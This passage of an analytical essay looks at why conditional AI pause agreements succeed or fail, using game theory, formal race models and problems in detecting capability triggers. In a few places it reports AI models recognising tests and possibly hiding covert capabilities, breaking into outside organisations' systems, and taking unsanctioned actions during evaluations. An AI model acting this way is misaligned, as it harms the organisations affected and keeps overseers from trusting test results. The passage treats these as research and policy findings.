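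Schelling also suggested dividing a large promise into small ones. If two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does, both will be tempted to let the other give first and then keep their own money. If they take turns giving small amounts, neither risks more than one payment. A pause could likewise replace one big halt, worth 40 to break, with perhaps eight smaller limits, worth 5 each to break. A party that sees no danger would keep each of them, even with q at 0.3. Schelling also advised against defining a violation by one critical point, which is how most conditional commitments define their triggers. The plan that OpenAI's leaders proposed in November 2026, with joint limits that rise in steps, is closer to what he recommended.

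Small steps help only if capabilities also arrive gradually. Powell discusses a model in which one state gives up territory to another a little at a time. The two never fight, because each concession changes the balance of power only slightly. But if one concession includes a mountain pass that gives its owner a large military advantage, the state giving up territory would rather fight than hand it over. The ability to automate AI research might give a similarly large advantage. If it arrives all at once, the decision to stop before it can't be divided into small steps.

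Fearon's model also shows a more modest benefit of signing early. Before parties can enforce an agreement, they have to choose one, and each will hold out for the version it prefers. The leader would rather have a pause that freezes everyone in place, while the others would rather have one that lets them catch up. The more the parties care about the future, the longer they hold out, because they expect to live with the terms for a long time. With plausible numbers (the better deal is worth 0.4 a year more than the worse one, and each side loses 0.5 a year while they argue), the expected delay is two and a half years at a discount rate of 10 percent and five years at 5 percent. So it makes sense to start early, if only to settle the terms before the trigger is met.

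But quick agreement can be a bad sign. If the parties expect that nobody will be able to enforce the deal, they have nothing to bargain over, and Fearon notes that a state may as well concede the terms "with no intention of observing the agreement". He expects serious negotiations mostly where the parties think they can solve the enforcement problem. By this standard, long arguments over inspection would be more encouraging than quick agreement on a short statement of principles.

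### Which game are the parties playing?

All of this assumes that the parties want a joint pause and fear only the temptation to break it. People who study the AI race disagree about whether that is true, and they usually frame the disagreement as one about which game the companies or countries are playing.

Axios described the situation in July 2026 as "the classic prisoner's dilemma", in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither defected. The employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter seem to see the race in much the same way. Cooperation is still possible if the game goes on long enough, because the threat of losing future cooperation can keep both sides from defecting, as it does in the third row of the table. Schelling observed that if one side can move first, only the side that moves second needs to be able to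 bind itself.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) rejects this description for a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. It argues that the race could lead to war, an AI system that nobody controls, or upheaval inside the winning country, so both countries would prefer that neither built it. The paper calls this a trust dilemma, better known as a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all work together but can each catch a hare alone. Each country prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races, so both outcomes are stable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence.

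The game is a stag hunt if dL is greater than g. With g at 40 and L at 100, a party that puts d, the added chance of catastrophe, above 40 percent will stop if the others do, even without punishment or sanctions. *The Manhattan Trap* requires only a "non-negligible" chance, which isn't enough with these numbers but would be if the loss were far larger. With L at 1,000, the threshold is 4 percent. If the others are already racing, however, one more racer may add only a few percentage points to the danger, and then the same party will race too.

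If everyone were in a stag hunt and knew it, a pause would be fairly easy. Powell thinks this kind of game explains costly conflict poorly unless someone can say why the parties would settle on the outcome that is worse for all of them. Mistrust is one possible reason, because neither government can see what the other believes about the danger, and a country that preferred to race would have good reason to claim it was in a stag hunt.

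Holden Karnofsky thinks both games are the wrong model. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025, he said the race is not a coordination problem, because many of those involved don't want to slow down. Some of them don't believe in the risks. For a rival like this, d is about zero, and another company's pause is just an opportunity. If it also thinks a joint pause is worth no more than an open race, c equals p and the right side of the condition is zero.

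| What the party believes | Gain now (g = 40, S = 0) | What would make it stop with the others |
|---|---|---|
| Defecting adds a 50% chance of catastrophe (stag hunt) | −10 | Confidence that the others will stop |
| Defecting adds a 30% chance (prisoner's dilemma) | 10 | A future loss of at least 10 |
| No added danger, and nothing to gain from a joint pause | 40 | A sanction of at least 40, or a change of mind |

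More patience or better inspections wouldn't get the party in the third row to pause, since an inspector would only confirm that it was still training. The remedy therefore depends on which game the parties are playing. In a stag hunt, they mainly need to reassure one another, but if Karnofsky is right, a voluntary agreement can't include the companies that most need to be in it, and somebody has to force or convince them.

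Fearon saw little value in arguing about which simple game fits a real case, because such arguments mostly turn into arguments about what each side wants, which the games can't settle. This seems right for AI. Different players could well be in different rows of the table, and a pause has to hold for every party close enough to the frontier to take advantage of it. Five companies that fear a catastrophe can't keep a pause going for long if a sixth doesn't fear one, because its progress makes the others' restraint look pointless.

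A company could find out what its rivals want by trying a small pause. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving proposed something like this in November 2026, in reply to an essay by the blogger Scott Alexander against pausing alone. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a company that stops its frontier training on its own terms, moves the staff to alignment and product work, and starts again if nobody joins it. Irving also disputes that a conditional pause must be easier to get than a unilateral one. A conditional pause requires a company to promise to act on ambiguous evidence, including guesses about what its rivals will do, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

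If the rivals are in a stag hunt, some of them will probably pause too. If they are the kind Karnofsky describes, they will speed up, and the company will have lost a few months. Karnofsky would probably call that a serious setback, since rivals could use those months to catch up while the public takes the pause for a false alarm. But the company would learn what its competitors do when someone pauses, which it can't learn from their signing an agreement.

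## What do formal models of AI races say about late defection?

The compliance condition in the last section treats the gain from defecting and the danger of defecting as fixed numbers. In a real race both would probably grow as AI became more capable, and a late pause is more likely to hold if the danger grows faster than the gain. Several recent models of AI races examine this. All are simple, with two self-interested players who agree about how dangerous the race is, and the numbers are mostly illustrative. Their results for late pauses differ, largely because of different assumptions about what happens to the danger when one player stops.

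### Stopping when danger outgrows profit

*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), makes the most direct comparison of danger and temptation. In its model, two firms develop a technology at the same steady speed, and each can stop for good at any time. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits forever rises as the leading firm's technology advances. Only development creates this risk, so once both firms have stopped, they can safely keep earning from what they have built.

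Two firms that are tied in the race will both be willing to stop once the risk of disaster from continuing is at least as high as the percentage growth in profits. If another month of development would raise a firm's profits by 5 percent, the firm keeps going until the chance of disaster in the next month reaches about 5 percent.

Competition for customers makes firms stop later, because better technology also wins business from the rival. In one of the paper's examples, firms that always split the market evenly stop when the chance that disaster has already struck reaches 22 percent. If the better product wins a larger share, they can carry on until that chance reaches 78 percent.

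In this model, the two firms can't agree to stop together before a certain point, because until then each would do better to let the other stop and carry on alone. After that point, a firm that stops can expect its rival to stop too, because the rival no longer gains enough from continuing. The temptation to defect is therefore strongest early on, and a late pause needs no penalties.

This result depends on each firm seeing immediately when the other stops. If detection is slow, the firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps adding to the danger, and both may race until there is a disaster. They also race if they have little trust in each other's willingness to stop. With moderate trust, faster detection can do harm at first, because each firm would rather wait for proof that the other has stopped.

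### Pausing while safety is still close

Stopping development may not end the danger, since someone could still steal or misuse a model that already exists. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026), a second model by the same economists, allows for this. Two firms choose how fast to develop and can change speed at any time. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research and institutional readiness, advances at a fixed speed, slower than a racing firm's. There is no danger while the leading firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, both firms risk a disaster, and a pause doesn't remove the risk until the threshold has caught up.

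The paper describes a "pacing" strategy for firms that are level with each other. They race below the threshold, and at the threshold they advance exactly as fast as safety does. If they are a little above it, they pause until safety catches up, but if they are too far above it, they race.

They race at that point because the wait for the safe period would be too long. They would give up years of profit growth and face the danger throughout, with a good chance of not surviving to enjoy the safe period. When the wait is long enough, it is more profitable to earn as much as possible before the disaster.

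To see where the cutoff lies, suppose that racing raises a firm's own profits by 10 percent a year and lowers its rival's by 5 percent. Both firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year, and safety advances half as fast as a racing firm's AI. Suppose also that the yearly risk of disaster doesn't depend on how far AI is ahead of safety.

| Yearly risk while AI is ahead of safety | Longest wait that level firms would accept | Stable strategies |
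|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | Racing |
| 3% | 1.2 years | Racing or pacing |
| 4% | 3.2 years | Racing or pacing |
| 6% | 5.7 years | Pacing |

The firms will wait longer when the risk is higher, but at every level of risk some waits are too long for them to accept. At a risk of 3 or 4 percent, the outcome depends on what they expect of each other. Both would be better off pacing, but each will race if it expects its rival to. They can keep each other to the slower pace by threatening to race forever after any violation.

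When one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up. A leader at the threshold may slow to the speed at which safety advances and let its rival catch up, after which both keep to that speed. A leader slightly above the threshold may pause, sometimes after a short extra sprint. If safety is far behind, the leader races forever.

A leader that slows down gives up its lead, so slowing down is usually worthwhile only if the rival will also slow down once the two are level. In one of the paper's examples, a leader facing a rival that never slows gets a payoff of 0.3396 from slowing down for a while and 0.3448 from racing, so it races. Something similar could happen with a conditional commitment if only the leader has met the trigger. The leader would stop while the others caught up, and it would have to rely on them to stop when they also met the trigger.

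Secret progress makes pacing harder to sustain. If firms see each other's models only after release, a firm can build a lead before anyone notices. In the table's example, firms can sustain pacing with a detection delay of up to 2.9 years if the risk is 3 percent, and about 11 years if it is 4 percent. These limits are long because profits in the example grow slowly. If profits, risk and discounting all moved ten times as fast, the limits would be a tenth as long. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside companies could shorten the delay.

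### A shared disaster that deters nobody

In both of these models, a firm that stops can reduce the danger by getting its rival to stop. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first posted in December 2025, assumes that it can't. Two states are racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive tasks at superhuman speed. The state that deploys first pays a cost, I. With probability π the system is safe and that state gains its full value, V. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each state D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are

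First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from disaster is the same whether a state goes first or second, so it cancels out when the state compares the two. Going first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the disaster would be.

For example, let V be 40, I be 10, D be 200 and the chance of safety 80 percent. The first state to deploy expects to lose 18 and the second expects to lose 40. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather go first than second. If D were doubled, they would expect to lose 58 and 80, and going first would still be better by 22. Tan calls the range of V in which states deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region". In this example it runs from 12.5 to 62.5, and doubling D raises the upper end to 112.5.

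In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find a similar problem among companies. Above a critical market size, companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Tan's result depends on comparing only first and second place. If one state waits, the other deploys at the same moment and at the same risk, so waiting can't prevent the disaster and, in the terms of the compliance condition, defecting adds no danger. That may be realistic in the last days of a race, but it excludes by assumption the aim of a pause agreement, which is for each side to wait because the other is waiting. Tan doubts that voluntary pauses would work, since they leave the payoffs unchanged. He expects reliable monitoring to calm the race while a rival is far from being able to deploy, but near the end, a state that sees its rival about to win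 might rush out an unsafe system.

Danger can even increase the temptation to go first if each state thinks it is the more careful one. In the example, going first is worth an extra 10 to a state that believes its own system is five percentage points more likely to be safe than its rival's. That alone would justify deploying a system that was otherwise worth nothing. The extra gain rises with D, so Tan expects a limited disaster to leave the race unchanged or speed it up. OpenAI's decision to pause training after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 seems to count against this, although that incident threatened OpenAI's own reputation more than its rivals'.

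Tan would change the payoffs by making the first state bear a private cost for unsafe deployment, or by giving the second state a share of the prize. In the example, the second state would need about 44 percent of the prize to remove the reason to deploy too soon. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a voluntary scheme funded by the race's own surplus. The accumulated funds would speed up safety research.

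### When self-interest favours a moratorium

The cost of a catastrophe matters again in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, because a state that pauses can prevent one. Two states each choose once between racing to superintelligence and pausing to make it safe. A state that pauses may still build it first, in which case there is no catastrophe. If a racing state builds it first, the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent, a figure based loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, and losing without one is worth 0 if the winner takes everything.

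Suppose two equally capable states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance of winning rises from 50 to 82 percent. The paper's formulas give the following choices, with the harm from a catastrophe measured as a multiple of the value of a safe win.

| Cost of catastrophe | What two equal states do |
|---|---|
| Below 1.6 | Both race |
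| 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses if it expects the other to pause |
| Above 8.9 | Each pauses whatever the other does |

A leader with an 88 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice will pause, even if its rival races, once the cost exceeds about 1.4. The state behind keeps racing until the cost reaches about 3.6, because a leader that pauses gives it a chance to overtake, so between those values only the leader pauses. This is the opposite of the usual worry about leaders giving up their advantage, but it assumes that a state can pause and still win, and a leader that had to halt all work would have much more to lose.

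The states choose only once, so the model can't show directly how the temptation to defect changes over time. It does show that a pause is harder when states are more certain they can build superintelligence. When the two equal states are less sure, they will pause together even if they rate the harm of a catastrophe at only about 0.8. As they got closer and their doubts faded, they would have to rate that harm about twice as high to keep pausing. The paper predicts that in a model with many decisions, pausing would make sense only until getting ahead of the rival was worth more than further work on safety.

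### The response window during a pause

The temptation to defect can keep growing after both sides have stopped. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) models a pause in which two countries stop making AI more capable while their supply of computing power continues to grow. If one restarts in secret, the other has a limited time to find out and respond, which Gan calls the response window.

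In the main example, the follower is six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because 81 percent of the follower's initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less to learn as the gap closes. Computing power doubles every six months, so the longer the pause lasts, the more the follower would have for a secret project. It could catch up in 8.61 months after a one-year pause and in 5.74 months after a two-year pause, although the gap in capability would be the same as on the first day.

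The countries rely on monitoring to deter this. Each gets 2.5 from a pause that both keep, 1.0 from an open race, 3.2 from a secret advance that succeeds, and 0.6 from waiting while the other advances. If monitors detect cheating in time, the open race resumes. Let m be the average number of detections per month while a country is cheating, and w the response window in months. The chance of escaping detection is e^(−mw), so a country complies if

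e^(−mw) × (3.2 − 1.0) ≤ 2.5 − 1.0

Cheating becomes unprofitable when mw is at least 0.383, which means a detection chance of about 32 percent. A country that cheated anyway would still go undetected about two times in three.

A shorter window requires faster monitoring, which costs more. Each country pays 27 times m for monitoring and gains 1.5 from the agreement, so neither will accept an m above about 0.0556. Dividing 0.383 by 0.0556 gives the critical window of 6.89 months. If the window is any shorter, enough monitoring to deter cheating costs each country more than it gains from the agreement.

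| Month of the pause | Response window | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The countries can sustain the agreement only until month 18.9, when the window reaches its critical length. By month 24, the pause is worth less than the 1.0 from an open race.

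If both countries commit to the same safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes safer and they can sustain it for longer, until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. By then the 36-month pause is so close to its end that a country that cheated couldn't catch up before the scheduled restart. Doubling the original cost prevents the agreement from starting. The agreement also fails at the original cost if the follower has as much computing power as the leader, because the follower could then catch up in 4.4 months.

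These dates are not forecasts. The values that countries place on survival and control are illustrative, and several technical inputs come from the AI Futures Project, whose Plan A proposes a five-year pause by the United States and China. The general result is that the window shrinks as long as computing power keeps growing, so a pause that also froze the supply of chips would keep it from shrinking.

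Gan also assumes that a leader overtaken during the pause has lost decisively. But in the example, a leader that waits the full 36 months and then restarts is still the first to build AI that surpasses top human experts, in month 39.6. If only finishing first matters, the follower gains much less by cheating.

The main example uses fairly mild risks, but in the scenario behind it, an open race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe and a 36-month pause carries a 2.3 percent chance. With risks that high, a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than join the race, so the follower has no punishment to fear. A race becomes survivable enough for the leader to restart only after 6.1 months of safety research. By month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive, so the agreement can hold for only about four months. Greater danger gives both countries more reason to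 pause, but it can also make the leader's threat to resume racing less believable.

### How early the trigger should be

The models give different answers about whether danger or temptation grows faster near the trigger, and so about where to set it.

| Model | Late in the race | Where this puts the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| *Racing to Ruin* | Danger overtakes temptation | Before firms would stop by themselves, with penalties to make them comply |
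| *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Temptation wins if safety is too far behind | Where capability first passes safety |
| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Temptation grows and shared danger has no effect | Before either side is able to deploy |
| *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | Temptation grows as doubts about success fade | While success is still uncertain |
| *Agreements Have a Clock* | Temptation grows during the pause | Early enough to set up monitoring before the window gets too short |

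*Racing to Ruin* is the only one of these models in which waiting makes a pause easier to keep, but this is a poor reason to wait, because the firms in its example would stop by themselves only after the chance of disaster had reached 78 percent. The model also assumes that the danger ends when development does. That could be roughly true if the main danger comes from training the next AI system, but it is wrong if the current system could be stolen or escape control.

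The models mostly favour an early trigger, and Gan's scenario gives an idea of how early. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing top human experts in every field. It covers the second half of that range of ability in about three months, and three quarters of the total danger falls in those months. A trigger at the halfway point would therefore leave about three months to check the evidence, agree on what it means and stop. To leave six months, the trigger would have to fire when AI had covered about 29 percent of the range. This suggests choosing a trigger by estimating how long a response would take and working back from the point AI must not reach.

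However, an early trigger fires while the danger is still low, which is when firms in *Racing to Ruin* have the strongest reason to ignore it. Penalties agreed in advance could offset this incentive, and the smaller steps that Schelling recommended might also help. The stable arrangement in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* is a speed limit that rises with safety. A trigger that worked the same way would slow development well before a long halt was necessary.

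All five models leave out things that would matter to a real pause. They treat a country or company as a single decision-maker, but *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* notes that the party in power in the United States faces a presidential election every four years. A government might refuse a pause that would benefit the country if the drawbacks came before the election and the benefits after it. Most of the results also assume two players, and the real race has more.

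The most important thing these models leave out for a conditional commitment is disagreement about the evidence. The players all know how high the risk is, and the monitors in Gan's model never raise a false alarm. In the example with the safety threshold, two firms that put the yearly risk at 4 percent could keep a pause going for up to three years, but if one of them thought it was 2 percent, that firm would keep racing.

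## Can anyone tell when the trigger has been crossed?

Unlike the players in these models, real developers and governments have to infer how dangerous the next step would be from test scores, computing budgets and accidents, and they often disagree about what the evidence means. If they can't agree that an AI system has a dangerous capability, the promise to pause never takes effect, however large the penalty for breaking it.

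### Capabilities that tests could reveal

Most company policies use a dangerous capability as the trigger. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed six such capabilities. He looked for ones that might appear fairly soon, would be hard to protect against and could do enormous damage. As a rough guide, a capability had to carry either a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion.

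| An AI model that can... | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Coach a non-expert through making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | See whether it can guide amateurs through a harmless laboratory task of similar difficulty |
| Raise several mid-level state weapons programmes to the standard of top experts in 2023 | See whether people with some expertise can use it to do harmless tasks that normally need top experts |
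| Raise a mid-level state's hacking to the standard of the best intelligence services | Have comparable hackers use it to attack organisations that have agreed to take part |
| Greatly speed up the discovery of valuable software flaws | Give it to specialists and count how many more flaws they find |
| Make professional persuasion much cheaper | Compare its cost per changed vote with that of advertising or canvassing |
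| Do the work of a top AI company's research teams at similar cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress | Compare the pace of progress with that of 2022 to 2024 |

Karnofsky used the term "limit evals" for the hardest tests that anyone could practically run within a year or so. The tests in companies' policies at the time were far easier and could reassure people only while models failed them. Once models pass, evaluators need harder tests, which are slow and expensive. Even passing a limit eval in a controlled setting would not prove that a model could cause harm in the real world. But Karnofsky thought people should assume that a model that passed one might well be dangerous, since nobody could run a harder test.

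Test scores can also be too low. They should reflect what a skilled and determined user could get out of the model, but a developer that would rather not find a capability can test with little effort and get a low score. The model itself may also behave differently in tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

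### Computing power, research speed and incidents

A trigger based on computing power avoids most of these problems. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting any training run above a set number of arithmetic operations, and mentions 10^25 as a possible first ceiling. The number is objective, and a developer can estimate it before training begins, so the pause can start before a dangerous model exists. The paper rejects capability tests as the main trigger because evaluators can't test for dangers that nobody has thought of.

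However, the number of operations is only an indirect sign of danger. As training methods improve, a fixed limit lets through increasingly capable models. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore want experts to revise the limit regularly, using broad capability tests as a guide. If a new model matched an older one's scores using a quarter of the computation, the experts might cut the limit to a quarter of its previous value. The limit would depend partly on these tests, which are imprecise, so the proposal includes a substantial safety margin.

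A third possible trigger is how much AI speeds up AI research, which is close to what many people fear most but is hard for outsiders to observe. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive private data, then redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

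Tests of research ability that are hard enough for current models are also running out. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that models now score near the top of the company's best task-based tests. One suite of software tasks included 19 that would take a person more than eight hours, and by February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

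The last candidate is an incident, such as a model breaking into a real company. Incidents persuade people more than scores do, but this kind of trigger is crossed only after something has gone wrong, and developers can miss incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 test transcripts that found three cases of Claude models getting into other organisations' systems. In August the company found a fourth case, dating from January, in transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

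A short test can also miss rare behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs by Britain's AI Security Institute. At that rate, an evaluator who did only three runs would have about an even chance of seeing no such actions.

| Trigger | When it fires | How a developer could avoid it | What outsiders can check |
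|---|---|---|---|
| Tested capability | During or after training | Test with little effort | A lot, if they can use the model |
| Training compute | Before training | Find more efficient methods, or hide chips | Chips and data centres |
| Speed-up of AI research | Once progress is already accelerating | Choose a flattering measure | Little without internal records |
| Incidents | After something has gone wrong | Fail to look, or fail to report | Whatever victims and developers disclose |

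The triggers can work together. For example, Anthropic's first policy used growth in computing power to decide when to run capability tests. Even then, somebody has to decide what an unclear test result means.

### Biology and the zone of ambiguity

The first trigger in Karnofsky's table has had more testing than most. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic was the only one of seven developers that had run a controlled trial of this kind. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had a version of Claude without its safeguards.

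A trial this small can miss a large effect. Suppose graders marked each plan pass or fail, and five of ten people with the model passed, compared with two of ten without it. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in six.

Anthropic turned on stricter safeguards as a precaution when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. By February 2026 its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly. Anthropic said that it therefore could not make a strong argument that the risk was low, but that the results were not a strong argument that it was high either. The company called this the "zone of ambiguity".

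The evidence on whether the trigger had been crossed was ambiguous, so Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to settle the question. The trial's results were ambiguous too. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so even a clear result would have applied to an outdated model.

The company made a firmer judgement about Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of the company's assessment, reports that the model had "likely crossed" the threshold for helping people with basic technical training. The safeguards had taken effect eleven months earlier, and nobody had to pause because they were supposed to be in place already.

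In fact, the safeguards had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons were missing from contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026, and that Anthropic hadn't noticed. A conditional commitment requires a developer to know both what its model can do and whether its safeguards work. For most of a year, Anthropic was unsure what its model could do and wrongly believed these filters were in place.

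The company sensibly acted before it was certain, but it considered the burden of adding these safeguards reasonable. If the precaution had been to stop training new models, the company probably would not have taken it based on the same evidence.

### How much a positive result proves

One worrying test result is rarely enough to establish that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model has crossed it, and that a test flags 80 percent of the models that have and 20 percent of those that haven't. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have crossed the threshold, and the test flags 80 of them. It also flags 180 of the other 900. Only 80 of the 260 flagged models, or 31 percent, have crossed the threshold.

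If the model also fails a second, independent test of the same quality, the chance that it has crossed the threshold rises to 64 percent. A party that wants to continue can therefore truthfully say after the first test that the model is probably still below the threshold, and after the second that there is still a 36 percent chance of a false alarm.

The parties will also start from different beliefs.

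| Chance of crossing, before testing | After one positive result | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (sceptic) | 8% | 25% | 57% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 88% |
| 30% (worried) | 63% | 87% | 96% |

After two positive results, the worried party is nearly certain the alarm is real, while the sceptic still thinks it is three times as likely to be false. Both have reasoned correctly. In practice they would probably disagree for longer, because real tests are rarely independent. Two quizzes by the same evaluators may share the same mistakes, in which case the second adds little evidence.

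Passing an easy test is even weaker evidence of danger. If 99 percent of dangerous models pass a quiz and 90 percent of harmless ones do too, passing raises the chance that a model is dangerous only from 10 to 11 percent, while failing lowers it to about 1 percent. Roughly the same thing happened in biology, where quick tests were reassuring while models failed them but became almost useless once models began to pass.

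Pausing can be worthwhile before anyone is sure that a model is dangerous. If continuing with a dangerous model would do ten times as much harm as a pause, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of danger is above 10 percent, and the first positive result is more than enough. But the parties may disagree about both harms as well as the probability, and the party that would lose from a pause has a reason to skew all three estimates in its own favour.

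### Pressure on the judge

The people who judge the tests inside a company know how the result will affect it. Karnofsky wrote that declaring a model past one of the company's higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging, because the policy would then have required the company to pause or slow down alone. He felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the capability, or that safeguards were on track. He didn't think the company had made any unreasonable decisions, but pressure can affect a judgment without anyone lying. In the worked example, a judge could avoid finding that the trigger had been crossed by starting from 2 percent instead of 10, or by asking for one more test.

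Anthropic's February 2026 revision relieved the pressure by dropping the implied promise to pause alone. The company now publishes regular reports on the level of risk, separately from any decision to stop. Karnofsky expects this to make the reports more honest, and he is probably right. But they are easier to write honestly because nothing drastic follows from them, so the change can't help anyone who wants the assessment to trigger a pause. Anthropic also still sets the thresholds itself, and between the February and August reports it updated those for automating AI research and for developing novel biological and chemical weapons.

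One way to keep the consequence is to add a safety margin, so that the alarm goes off well before the danger. In the example, the evaluators might lower the score that counts as positive until the test caught 95 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flagged 40 percent of harmless ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would miss 5 dangerous ones instead of 20, but halt 360 harmless ones instead of 180. Developers that had stopped several times over harmless models would probably start to ignore the alarm.

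Another way is to reverse the burden of proof. Suppose an agreement requires a pause only when the chance of danger reaches 90 percent. Starting from 10 percent, reaching that threshold takes four positive results in a row. If each test takes several months, the model will be obsolete before the last one. If the agreement instead lets a developer continue only when the chance is below 5 percent, a single positive result stops the work until two negative ones have outweighed it.

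Reversing the burden of proof means that a judge's delay favours caution, but it also requires some way to show that a model is safe. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no agreed way to measure whether more capable AI systems would work against human control. Training may simply teach models to do well on the benchmarks that companies use. A strict burden of proof for that loss-of-control danger could make a conditional pause indefinite, and companies that expected this would be less willing to sign.

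The parties could also leave probabilities out of the agreement and promise to pause after a particular test result. This would give the judge much less room for interpretation. But the parties would have to choose the test years ahead, and a rule that relied on the quick biology tests would now stop nearly every leading developer, whether or not its models were dangerous.

### Handing the judgement to outsiders

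An outside assessor doesn't lose money when a company pauses. In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access to Anthropic, similar to an employee's. METR was already reviewing the company's risk reports, and those reviews give some idea of what an outsider can establish.

Anthropic's August report put the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) at "low", up from "very low" in February. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's opinion on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling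 out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

If the risk is low mainly because models have limited capabilities, that finding will become less reassuring as they improve. And if the company's methods would have produced a "low" rating whether or not the risk was low, the rating is weak evidence. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact what they wrote. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

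In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR came closer to saying that a model had crossed a line. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The review appeared on 5 November, almost four months later. In Gan's scenario, a trigger halfway to AI that surpasses top human experts leaves about three months to respond, so an assessor who needed four months to judge a crossing even plausible would be too late.

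An earlier review, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, had a similar problem. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish this. METR's own confidence came partly from evidence that appeared after the release, including the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. Such evidence isn't available when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

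Critics also doubt that METR is independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to people at AI companies, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. An accountant with similar ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR discloses the ties, and its willingness to criticise Anthropic's evidence is some evidence of independence. But it is hard for an assessor to announce that a company must stop when the company can dismiss it.

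Cotra, who works with METR, thinks it is too early to talk about verification, because companies' claims about safety are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. She would rather have outsiders investigate the main questions and publish as much evidence as they can, so that other scientists can check their reasoning. But Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* that the White House decided not to publish its framework for evaluating frontier AI capabilities. If a threshold is unpublished, outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed it.

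### Could a single number settle it?

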